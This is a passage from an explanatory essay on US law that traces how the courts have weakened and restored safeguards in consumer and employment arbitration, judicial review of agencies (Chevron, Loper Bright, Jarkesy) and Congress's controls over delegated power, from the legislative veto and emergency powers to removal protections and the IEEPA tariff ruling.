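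*Hall Street* makes the Court's promise in *Mitsubishi* harder to keep. Arbitrators now decide claims under discrimination, consumer and securities law, but a judge usually has to enforce their award even when she disagrees with how they read the statute.

### Class actions and claims too small to bring alone

The other condition in *Mitsubishi*, that a claimant must be able to vindicate its rights effectively, depends heavily on cost. In *Green Tree v. Randolph* (2000), the buyer of a mobile home said she could not afford to arbitrate her claim against a lender. The Court accepted that high fees could defeat a federal right, but required her to prove that she would face them. Her contract did not mention fees, so she lost. The four dissenters thought the lender should have had to say whether she would face high fees, because it had drafted the clause and arbitrated regularly.

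People with small claims can share their costs through a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many. Companies began to add class-action bans to their arbitration clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained that the company had charged about $30 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. California courts refused to enforce class-action bans in standard consumer contracts if the sums were small and the company had allegedly schemed to cheat large numbers of people.

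The Court held by five votes to four that the Act overrode California's rule. Justice Scalia argued that class arbitration was slow and formal, and that arbitrators would need to protect absent class members. He also argued that it was too risky for defendants, who would hardly "bet the company with no effective means of review". The Court had found limited review acceptable for investors and employees, but here treated it as a reason to protect companies from a large award.

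AT&T's clause was unusually generous. The company paid the costs of any claim that was not frivolous and promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than the company's last settlement offer. A customer who complained would probably have got the $30 back. But few people complain about such a small amount, and the company could keep what it had collected from everyone else.

The merchants in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) had no such generous clause. They alleged that American Express had used its market power to force them to accept its credit cards at fees about 30 percent higher than those of competing cards. A merchant could recover at most $38,549, even with the triple damages that antitrust law allows, but the necessary expert evidence would cost several hundred thousand dollars and perhaps more than a million. The merchants had agreed to arbitrate individually, and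 the U.S. Supreme Court held them to that agreement by five votes to three. Justice Scalia wrote that antitrust law does not guarantee "an affordable procedural path" for every claim. He called the effective-vindication rule a dictum, a remark on which the earlier decision had not depended. He wrote that the rule would certainly prevent a contract from forbidding a federal claim and might prevent impossibly high filing fees, but did not cover the cost of proving the case.

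Justice Kagan, dissenting in *American Express Company v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), answered that the rule had been an essential condition of *Mitsubishi*. Her argument is the stronger one, because the 1985 majority stated a condition when it said that antitrust law would keep its force "so long as" the claimant could effectively vindicate its rights. She also thought that the 2013 majority had focused too much on class actions. The contract also stopped merchants from joining their claims, sharing an expert report or recovering its cost if they won. American Express could have kept its ban on class actions if it had allowed some other way to share or shift the expense. The majority worried that judges would have to estimate the cost and value of each claim before arbitration could begin, which would destroy its speed, but nobody disputed the figures in this case.

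Five years later, in *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), employees who wanted to sue together over wages relied on the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who act collectively. The U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that this protection concerned unions and collective bargaining, not court procedure, as SCOTUSblog explains. Justice Ginsburg answered that the labor laws of the 1930s existed to stop employers from making isolated workers sign away their power to act together. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "the policy may be debatable but the law is clear", and the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court rules for employers in significant arbitration case* notes his reminder that Congress could change the law.

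The effective-vindication rule probably survived *Epic Systems*, though Stone believes the decision may have abandoned it altogether. Appeals courts have since used the rule against online lenders who tried to exclude federal law entirely through their arbitration clauses. The rule still prevents an open waiver of federal rights, but it does little for someone who has a right and cannot afford to prove the claim.

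### How many people, and what they agreed to

According to Stone, the share of employees subject to these clauses rose from about 2 percent in 1992 to 56 percent by 2018. The 56 percent figure comes from Alexander Colvin's survey of private employers and represents about 60 million nonunion workers. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton 2024) also cites Imre Szalai's finding that 81 percent of Fortune 100 companies used arbitration clauses in consumer contracts. Colvin's and Szalai's figures are now several years old, and *Epic Systems* gave employers another reason to adopt the clauses just as Colvin's survey appeared.

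Contract law generally treats a signature as consent, whether or not the person has read the document. That rule works reasonably well for merchants who use the same form every week. It is less convincing in an Arizona case where a clinic's forms for a 21-year-old patient included an arbitration agreement. No one explained it to her, and the state's supreme court refused to enforce it. Some federal judges also asked whether employees had accepted arbitration knowingly and voluntarily, but other federal courts rejected that test. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, surveyed credit card holders whose contracts contained arbitration clauses. Fewer than 7 percent understood that they could not sue in court.

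### Does arbitration help people with small claims?

Defenders of arbitration argue that court is a poor alternative for most workers and consumers, because lawyers turn down small cases. The law professor Samuel Estreicher compared litigation to a system that gives a few people Cadillacs and everyone else rickshaws. He thought arbitration could give most people a Saturn, then a modest and reliable car.

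The outcome data support part of his case. Colvin's 2011 study of employment cases at the American Arbitration Association found that arbitrators took an average of about a year to decide cases that went to a hearing, much faster than most trials. Employers usually paid the arbitrator. But employees won only 21 percent of the cases that ended in an award, and the median award was $36,500. Both figures were well below the usual results of employment trials, and Stone cites other studies with similar findings.

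A 2019 study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reached the opposite conclusion, finding that employees won 32 percent of arbitrations and 11 percent of court cases. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Colvin compared arbitration with trials, which few lawsuits reach, while the Chamber's study included court cases that judges had ended earlier. Neither comparison shows much about settlements, which end most disputes. Both also leave out people who never brought a claim, the group that matters most to the argument about access.

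According to the Bureau's 2015 study, arbitrators who decided consumer finance disputes filed in 2010 and 2011 awarded consumers a total of less than $400,000 in damages and debt relief. Class settlements in the same field made about 32 million people a year eligible for payment. Many eligible people never claim, and lawyers take a share of the money, but the difference is still so large that individual arbitration cannot have replaced class actions for small consumer claims. The argument for arbitration is stronger for an employee with a medium-sized claim, who might get a hearing within a year and might otherwise find no lawyer.

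### Congress and the claimants' lawyers respond

In July 2017 the Bureau issued a rule that would have stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Congress cancelled it within months, after the Vice President broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate.

Five years later, Congress restored access to the courts for a narrower group. The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, which President Biden signed in March 2022, followed a public campaign by women whose complaints had been kept in confidential proceedings. The House passed it 335 to 97, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote. A person who alleges sexual harassment or assault can now reject an arbitration clause or a ban on joining a class action if she agreed to it before the dispute. She may still choose arbitration once she knows what the dispute is about, much as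 shipping companies could under the English Act of 1979. The statute also requires a court to decide whether it applies, whatever the contract says, which reverses *Rent-A-Center* for these disputes. Some judges have let the whole lawsuit stay in court, including related claims about pay or race.

Bills before the current Congress would do the same for age and race discrimination, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a broader bill would cover most employment, consumer, antitrust and civil rights disputes. The House passed a version of it in 2019, but the Senate did not.

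Claimants' lawyers have restored some of the pressure of a class action by filing thousands of individual claims at once against companies that insist on individual arbitration and promise to pay the fees. About 5,000 DoorDash couriers did this in 2019, at a filing fee of $1,900 each for the company. DoorDash resisted paying, and a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate the claims as its contract required. Amazon removed the arbitration clause from its consumer terms in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims.

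Other companies rewrote their clauses so that arbitrators would hear a few cases first or decide claims in batches. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce Live Nation's batching rules for ticket buyers, partly because the rules would have bound buyers to the results of earlier cases they had no chance to take part in. Horton thinks arbitration fees also give companies a reason to try AI arbitrators.

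## Court review of United States agencies

People who go to arbitration have agreed to it, at least on paper, but hardly anyone agrees to let a government agency decide a case against them. American judges therefore needed other grounds for accepting agencies as decision-makers, and they set conditions. Most of those conditions had weakened by the late 1980s. The Supreme Court at least partly restored two of them on consecutive days in June 2024.

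### The terms of *Crowell v. Benson*

In 1927 Congress created a compensation scheme for injured dock and harbor workers. Employers had to pay whether or not they were at fault, and a federal official called a deputy commissioner decided each claim. A worker named Knudsen claimed against Benson, who denied being his employer. The deputy commissioner, Letus Crowell, ruled for Knudsen, partly on evidence a court would not have admitted, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Benson sued, and the trial judge heard the witnesses himself and found that Knudsen was not Benson's employee.

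In 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the scheme but kept questions of law for the courts. The deputy commissioner's findings on ordinary facts, such as how an accident happened and how badly it injured the worker, were final if evidence supported them. Congress had wanted a "prompt, continuous, expert, and inexpensive" way to handle thousands of similar claims, and judges had long relied on juries and court-appointed assessors to find facts.

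The courts also kept the power to decide two facts: whether the injury had happened on navigable waters and whether the worker was an employee. Because Congress's constitutional power to impose this kind of liability depended on both, a judge had to decide them on fresh evidence, without giving any weight to the deputy commissioner's view. Chief Justice Hughes warned that otherwise "finality as to facts becomes in effect finality in law". An official who makes the final decision on who counts as an employer can extend his power to people Congress never put under it.

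Justice Brandeis, dissenting, saw no reason to treat employment differently from the many other facts that could defeat a claim, such as the worker's drunkenness. He objected that a longshoreman might have to prove the same facts twice before he was paid. The majority answered that few employers went to court.

Brandeis's view prevailed in practice. In 1946 Justice Frankfurter wrote that he had supposed the key-facts rule "had earned a deserved repose". In 1972 Congress replaced the lawsuits on which the rule depended with appeals based on the agency's own record. The Court never formally overruled this part of *Crowell*, and a similar rule survives where a mistake would do the most harm. A person facing deportation who has a serious claim to be a citizen can still have a judge decide that claim afresh. Elsewhere the safeguard seems to have been excessive from the start, since it made both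 sides pay for two trials and courts could overturn findings that lacked evidence even without it.

### The Administrative Procedure Act

Agencies multiplied during the New Deal, and in 1946 Congress set general requirements for them in the Administrative Procedure Act. To make a rule, an agency usually had to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final choice. If another statute required a decision "on the record" after a hearing, the agency had to hold something close to a trial, with witnesses, cross-examination and a written decision that gave findings and reasons.

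Section 706 of the Act required judges to accept facts found in a formal hearing if substantial evidence supported them, and to accept policy choices unless they were "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". On legal questions, it provided only that the court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The House and Senate reports, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), explained that such questions were "for courts rather than agencies to decide in the last analysis".

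### Hearings, juries and judges

The formal hearing was the first of these protections to shrink. Trial-type hearings on rules could be very slow. The Food and Drug Administration took about eleven years, and thousands of pages of testimony, to decide that peanut butter must be at least 90 percent peanuts, when manufacturers wanted 87 percent. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), two railroads demanded an oral hearing before the Interstate Commerce Commission changed the daily charges for using other companies' freight cars. The statute let the Commission act only "after hearing". The Supreme Court held that these words were not equivalent to "on the record", so written submissions were enough. Few statutes contain the phrase "on the record", and formal hearings on rules almost disappeared.

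Four years later, in *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Court unanimously held that agencies could impose some penalties without a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most civil lawsuits for money. The company faced a $600 penalty under the workplace safety law after a worker fell through a roof opening and died. The Court reasoned that the claim belonged to the government and rested on a duty that Congress had newly created, so Congress could leave enforcement to an agency.

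In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), the Supreme Court relied partly on consent, much as courts do in arbitration, to let an agency decide a claim that would normally go to a judge. Schor complained to the Commission that his broker had broken the law, and the broker claimed the money that Schor owed on his account, an ordinary debt of the kind courts had always decided. Schor had insisted that the Commission hear the whole dispute, but after he lost, he argued that it had no power over the debt. The Court held that he had waived his right to a judge. It added that the parties' consent could not settle whether Congress had taken too much work from the courts, but it thought this intrusion was small. Schor's waiver came after the dispute had arisen, unlike most of the waivers in the arbitration cases.

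### *Chevron* deference

The most far-reaching change came in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install more polluting equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group challenged this policy and lost in the Supreme Court.

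The Court set out two steps for such cases. If Congress had clearly answered the question, the judge applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if she would have chosen a different one. Judges therefore deferred to agencies on a question of law. The opinion did not mention the Administrative Procedure Act.

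The Justices apparently did not think they were changing much. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, admitted during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." His remark is a good argument for asking experts to help, but it is not evidence that agencies had proved reliable at reading statutes, and nobody had checked how often they got the law right. The opinion relied on the complexity of the scheme, the EPA's detailed reasoning and the agency's accountability through the President.

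Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and 53.6 percent when they did not. They won only 38.5 percent of the time when judges reviewed the question de novo. When judges applied *Chevron*, agencies won 93.8 percent of the cases that reached its second step and 39 percent of those that ended at the first.

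These figures do not show that deference caused the difference, because judges had some freedom to choose the test, and a judge who already agreed with an agency had no reason not to defer to it. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, compared periods instead, using language models to find agency interpretations in about 500,000 published decisions and record who won. In the appeals courts, agencies won roughly 60 percent of the time before 1938, when judges deferred least, and about as often from 1938 to 1983 and under *Chevron*. Stiglitz also compared the same judges and agencies before and after *Chevron* was decided in 1984. Nearly all his estimates for the appeals courts ruled out an effect as large as five percentage points, the average difference between two randomly chosen appeals courts.

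One possible explanation is that agencies adopted bolder readings of statutes once they expected deference, which would hide some of its effect. Stiglitz puts more weight on how judges work. Whatever the official test, they lack the time to examine most agency cases afresh, and in the few they care about, they could always declare the statute clear and decide for themselves. This seems plausible, and it would mean much de novo review before *Chevron* was close to nominal. But a stable average win rate can also hide changes in which cases agencies win.

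### Hard look review

Judges began to examine agencies' reasons more closely even as they gave agencies more freedom on legal questions. In 1981 the federal auto safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It had learned that manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted that enough people would leave them attached. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set the cancellation aside because doubts about detachable belts did not justify giving up on airbags, and the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

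Lawyers call this hard look review. The judge checks that the agency examined the evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and gave an explanation that fits the facts, but does not choose the policy. The Act did not require such demanding review, since judges could have read "arbitrary" to cover only the most extreme decisions. Judges strengthened this safeguard through reinterpretation, which had weakened other safeguards, a year before *Chevron*.

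Agencies protect themselves against hard look review by writing longer explanations. Caputo describes a recent change to the air quality standard for fine particles, in which the EPA took three years to alter one number, processed 700,000 comments and published an explanation of about 200 pages. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement". He argues that such layers of procedure have made government harder for the public to understand. The Supreme Court has since relaxed part of this review, telling judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental studies.

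### June 2024

On June 27, 2024, the Court restored the right to a jury in some penalty cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. Since 2010 the Commission had been able to seek penalties in such cases either in court or before one of its own administrative judges. It chose one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. This was substitution, since Jarkesy would have had the right to a jury in court. Justice Gorsuch cited a report that the Commission won about 90 percent of its contested in-house cases and 69 percent of those in court. The Commission may, however, have sent different kinds of cases to each.

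In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held six to three that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury, because the charge closely resembled an old common-law claim for fraud and the penalty was meant to punish. It left *Atlas Roofing* in force for duties unknown to the common law, such as detailed safety standards. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had passed more than 200 statutes letting agencies impose civil penalties, and the status of many is now uncertain.

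The Court overruled *Chevron* the next day. Herring fishing companies had challenged a rule that could make them pay up to an estimated $710 a day for government-required observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts relied mainly on section 706, in which Congress set deferential tests for facts and policy but none for law. He concluded that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves.

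The decision left some deference in place. A judge may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the view rests on technical facts or the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, for instance by using a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Earlier decisions that upheld particular rules under *Chevron* remain binding.

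Postell (2026) argues in *Chevron and Chadha* that many questions treated as interpretation were really policy choices, because the statutes had no definite meaning to find. On that view, courts should now apply hard look review to much of what *Chevron* used to cover.

### The case for deference

Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* sets out the main arguments for *Chevron*, beginning with agency expertise. One statute regulates "proteins", for example, so someone has to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as one. The Food and Drug Administration has scientists who can answer that question, and few judges would feel confident answering it themselves.

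She also argued that filling gaps in a statute often means making policy. For example, Congress once ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. Deciding how many sightseeing flights that permits requires a compromise between competing interests, and an agency answers to a President whom voters can remove. Barnett, Boyd and Walker, in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, describe *Chevron* as partly an attempt to limit the influence of judges' politics on such choices.

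The government added an argument from uniformity. An agency's reading applies across the country, whereas regional appeals courts can disagree for years.

Roberts answered that experts can inform a judge without binding her, and that *Chevron* had required deference even on nontechnical questions. He saw no reason to think Congress would prefer a uniform reading to a correct one. He also thought *Chevron* had made the law less stable, because an agency could change its reading of the same words whenever it liked.

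His answer on expertise is convincing for questions about how far an agency's power extends, where the agency has an interest in the result. It is weaker for the Grand Canyon, because judges can't find the right number of flights in a dictionary. The exception for delegated choices may cover that case, but then much depends on which words judges treat as delegating a choice. Early evidence gives Kagan some support on uniformity. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025), appeals courts were already diverging on how much weight to give an agency's view.

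### How agencies have fared since

Courts took up the new rule quickly. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counted more than 400 citations in the first six months. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, then studied 91 decisions from the first 14 months that seriously engaged with it. Agencies' readings prevailed in 52 of them, or 57 percent, but the rate varied greatly with the way the court resolved the case:

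| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency a choice | 18 | 16 |
| The court found the best reading of an unclear statute | 49 | 27 |

Agencies still win almost every case in which a judge finds that Congress gave them a choice, much as they did at *Chevron*'s second step. They do worst when the judge thinks the statute is clear, as they did under *Chevron*.

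Whether 57 percent is a large fall depends on the comparison. Goodwin and Holm compare it with rates of 70 percent or more under *Chevron*. The closest match is probably Barnett and Walker's figure of 71 percent, which covers all the interpretations in their study, whichever test the judges applied. The drop is about 14 points from that figure, but only about 3 points from Stiglitz's long-run average of about 60 percent. With a sample of 91, the 57 percent figure could also be ten points too high or too low by chance, and companies may now be bringing different cases.

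The Justice Department, which defends agencies in court, has seen little change. Lucero (2026) reports in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* that one of the department's lawyers said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of the law. Thomson Reuters quotes a department lawyer calling agency win rates "pretty consistent, at least so far".

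*Loper Bright* has nevertheless determined the outcome of some cases. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (2025) cites *Restaurant Law Center*, a challenge to a Labor Department rule on tipped workers' pay. The trial court upheld the rule under *Chevron*, but the appeals court struck it down after *Loper Bright*.

The two sides interpret the agencies' 57 percent win rate differently. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation, and Goodwin has called *Loper Bright* "anti-democratic". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) replies that a lower rate should be expected if *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers. That is possible, but a win rate cannot establish it, because agencies would also lose more often if judges had begun to misread technical statutes.

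### Why review could return after forty years

Congress had never removed the statutory instruction that courts decide "all relevant questions of law", so the challengers could ask the Court to enforce an existing safeguard. In 2016 Republicans in Congress introduced bills to require de novo review expressly. None became law, but the Court later reached much the same result. English traders who want the case stated back, by contrast, would need a new Act of Parliament. The surviving text was not enough by itself, since it had been in force throughout the *Chevron* years, and Kagan pointed out that it does not specify de novo review.

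Some of the people who wanted more review also had the money and the motive to keep seeking it. Stiglitz gives the example of a rule that costs an industry $100 million a year. If a lawsuit costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of winning, the expected savings from the first year alone cover its cost, and the savings continue in later years. Advocacy groups can also wait for a suitable case. Ryan Mulvey, who wrote the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's reply, was one of the lawyers on the fishing companies' brief in *Loper Bright*. By contrast, a credit card customer with a $30 complaint and an arbitration clause has neither the incentive nor the means to spend years trying to change the law.

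The Supreme Court could restore its own power by ending *Chevron* deference, which it had created. This required no bill or President's signature, whereas Congress could not simply revive the legislative veto after the Court struck it down. The Court therefore avoided the retrieval problem, the difficulty of taking back a power when its holder can block the law needed to do it. The Court said it had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Three new Justices joined between 2017 and 2020, and all three voted to overrule *Chevron*.

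Kagan complained that the majority had made itself "the country's administrative czar". The win rates so far suggest that she exaggerated, but she was right that the Court had ruled on the extent of its own authority. The restored review also depends on continued support from a majority of the Court. A later Court could return to deference without any change to the statute, just as the Court adopted deference in 1984.

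## Congress's controls over the powers it delegates

Congress has supervised delegated power alongside judges by reserving a right to cancel officials' decisions, protecting some officials from dismissal by the President, and setting dates on which certain powers expire. The Supreme Court struck down the right to cancel decisions in 1983 and most of the protection from dismissal in 2026. Both times, the officials kept the powers that Congress had granted on those conditions. Expiry dates have been more durable, and one ended a tariff in July 2026.

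### The legislative veto

A legislative veto let Congress cancel an official's use of a delegated power without passing a new law. Some statutes required both Houses to agree and others let one House act alone, but the President had no say in either case. Congress could therefore grant a power in broad terms, see how officials used it, and stop the uses it disliked. It enacted the first legislative veto in 1932, and in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court counted 295 such provisions in 196 statutes.

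Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend a deportation that would cause extreme hardship, and an immigration judge suspended Chadha's. The same law let either House of Congress overrule the suspension. In December 1975 the House of Representatives overruled six suspensions, including Chadha's, without debate or a recorded vote.

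The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the House's vote had changed his legal rights and was therefore legislation, which must pass both Houses and go to the President for signature or veto. Justice Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason: he thought the House had in effect decided one man's case without the procedures that protect people in court. His objection is persuasive on these facts, because the House's vote preserved Congress's authority but harmed someone who had no chance to answer.

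Justice White replied in dissent that the Attorney General's decision had also changed Chadha's legal rights, and that nobody thought the decision had to pass both Houses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Role of Delegation Theories in Deforming the Constitution* agrees, and adds that ordinary agency law has no rule allowing a principal to delegate to a stranger but not to a subordinate.

The immigration act provided that if one part was invalid, the rest should stand, so the Court's majority severed the veto and left the Attorney General's power intact. Justice Rehnquist, also dissenting, thought the act's history showed that Congress would not have granted the power without the veto.

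Courts went on to sever legislative vetoes from other statutes. Judges could still review many of the executive's decisions under those statutes, so The Volokh Conspiracy overstates the result when it calls it "an unconstrained delegation to the Executive". But Congress had lost a condition of its grant, and it could change or withdraw the grant only by passing a law that the President might veto.

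### Ending an emergency

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President freeze assets, block transactions and restrict trade once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. These powers became much harder for Congress to control after *Chadha*. Since the 1985 amendment to the National Emergencies Act, Congress has had to pass a law to end such an emergency.

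The table shows how many votes Congress needs to stop a President who objects, assuming that every member votes.

| Means of stopping him | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Legislative veto by one House | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate |
| Legislative veto by both Houses | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate |
| New law passed over his veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |
| Automatic expiry | None |

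Congress can delegate a power with 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, because a President will usually sign a bill that gives him more authority. Taking the power back against his wishes requires 290 and 67 votes to override his veto, which Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, calls a "historically rare supermajority". The President can therefore keep the power with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. The Senate's practice of requiring 60 votes to end most debates makes it harder both to delegate a power and to take it back, but a veto override still requires two-thirds of both chambers.

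Congress tested the new rule in 2019 on President Trump's border emergency. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have been enough under the 1976 version of the Act, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed.

Congress can still end an emergency when the President is willing to give up the emergency powers. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, about a month before he had planned to end it himself. Such cases provide little evidence of what happens when a President wants to keep the powers.

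Congress lost the legislative veto, and its other controls over emergencies have also been weak. The National Emergencies Act requires each House to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but for more than forty years neither House held a vote. The President can also extend an emergency beyond its one-year limit just by giving notice. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA were still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago. Since 1990, Presidents have declared an average of 1.5 new emergencies a year under that Act.

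### Commissioners the President could not freely dismiss

Congress could also limit the President's influence over a power by giving that power to officials he could not freely dismiss. In 1914 it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prevent unfair methods of competition. The FTC had five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The President could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

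In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC who had once called the agency "an instrument of oppression". Roosevelt gave none of the reasons for which the statute allowed removal. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the executor.

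The Court had to distinguish *Myers v. United States* (1926), which had held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The 1935 opinion described the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", or partly like a court's and partly like a legislature's. On that view, a commissioner did not exercise the President's power and could be independent of him.

Within weeks of the ruling, the House relied on it to add protection from dismissal to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. Congress later set up dozens of agencies on the FTC's model.

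In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held the commissioners' protection from removal unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

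Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, and that the officials who use it are his assistants. He relied heavily on the First Congress's debates in 1789 about who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. In his reading, Congress decided that the Constitution gave the President this power and that no statute could limit it. The FTC now enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules and has won penalties in the billions of dollars. Roberts saw all of this as executive work, although the Court had described the FTC's work differently in 1935.

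He also argued that voters know whom to blame for an agency's decisions only if the President controls it. This argument deserves weight, because making a human answerable for decisions is a common safeguard. That safeguard is weaker if no elected official can dismiss a commissioner for a bad policy.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that the President already had considerable influence over the FTC. He chose its chair, could shape its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties. The FTC's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. She thought Congress could reasonably balance this influence against expertise, stability and impartiality.

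She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. If the President can dismiss commissioners freely, long terms and a limit on one party's seats achieve little, because he can cut the terms short and remove everyone from the other party. After the dismissals of March 2025, only two commissioners remained, both Republicans.

### What Congress would have done without the protection

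Sotomayor accused the Supreme Court of "a profound bait and switch". She argued that for ninety years Congress had created agencies on the understanding that it could protect their leaders from removal, and that those agencies now had the same powers but were under the President's control. She quoted a 1941 history of the independent commissions, according to which nobody had proposed creating the FTC without independence.

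Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared this concern. He asked whether Congress would have delegated so much to these agencies if it had known the President would come to control them. He answered "Maybe", then "very possibly not". Congress had also given broad powers to agencies whose heads the President could always dismiss, which suggests that independence was not always essential. But James Landis, a leading defender of the New Deal agencies, had noticed that broad grants of power tended to go to independent ones.

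Gorsuch was particularly worried about a President who combines several agencies' powers. A business that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but perhaps not if the FTC also outlawed one of its trade practices and the securities regulator announced a new crime. Under the old arrangement, the President would have needed the cooperation of commissioners at each agency, whom he could not easily replace.

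The majority replied in a footnote that Congress's wishes matter only when a court decides whether to sever an invalid provision. That issue was not before the Court. In similar cases, the Court had removed the protection and left the agency in place. It had asked in those cases whether Congress would have preferred no agency to one whose members the President could dismiss at will.

The choice between an unprotected agency and no agency leaves out a likely third possibility. If Congress could not have protected the commissioners, it might have given the FTC fewer powers, or powers that expired. A court can't rewrite the statute to do that, so it must choose between the other two options, which favors keeping the agency. Congress could still reduce the FTC's powers, but the President would now have a much stronger reason to veto the bill.

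The decision did not cover every protected official. The majority left open the status of judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court and treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a possible exception. It cited the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that influenced monetary policy but were not fully under the President's control. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which Sotomayor quotes, the Court accepted the Federal Reserve's independence because the country's founders had feared even the suspicion that politicians were manipulating monetary policy.

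Sotomayor agreed with that reasoning but saw no good explanation for confining it to monetary policy. Other agencies that may lose their independence include those responsible for nuclear power, dangerous consumer products and chemical disasters. Their officials may have to make decisions that are unpopular with the White House. The majority's answer rests on history and doesn't show that political pressure would do less harm in those fields.

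### A tariff with an end date

IEEPA came before the Supreme Court after President Trump used it to impose tariffs in 2025. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then set tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods rose to 145 percent before he changed it.

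On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorize tariffs. The Act let the President "regulate" importation, but it did not mention tariffs or duties, and a tariff is a tax. Congress had delegated its tariff power explicitly in other statutes. No President before Trump had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in almost fifty years.

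The retrieval problem influenced some Justices' reasoning. Roberts, writing on this point only for himself and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, noted that on the government's reading only a veto-proof majority could restrain the President. Gorsuch compared Congress with a private employer, who can withdraw an agent's authority if the agent goes too far in the employer's view, but Congress may need the agent's signature to do so. Gorsuch concluded that courts should require clear words before finding that Congress has delegated an extraordinary power. Amar makes the same argument against broad readings of such statutes.

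Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary interpretation. Requiring clear words can stop a President from claiming a new power under an old statute, but it doesn't help Congress take back a power it clearly granted.

Roberts contrasted IEEPA with tariff statutes that contain firm limits. One is Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the President impose a surcharge to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The surcharge cannot exceed 15 percent, and it expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. A Section 122 tariff began on February 24, four days after the ruling, and lapsed on July 24.

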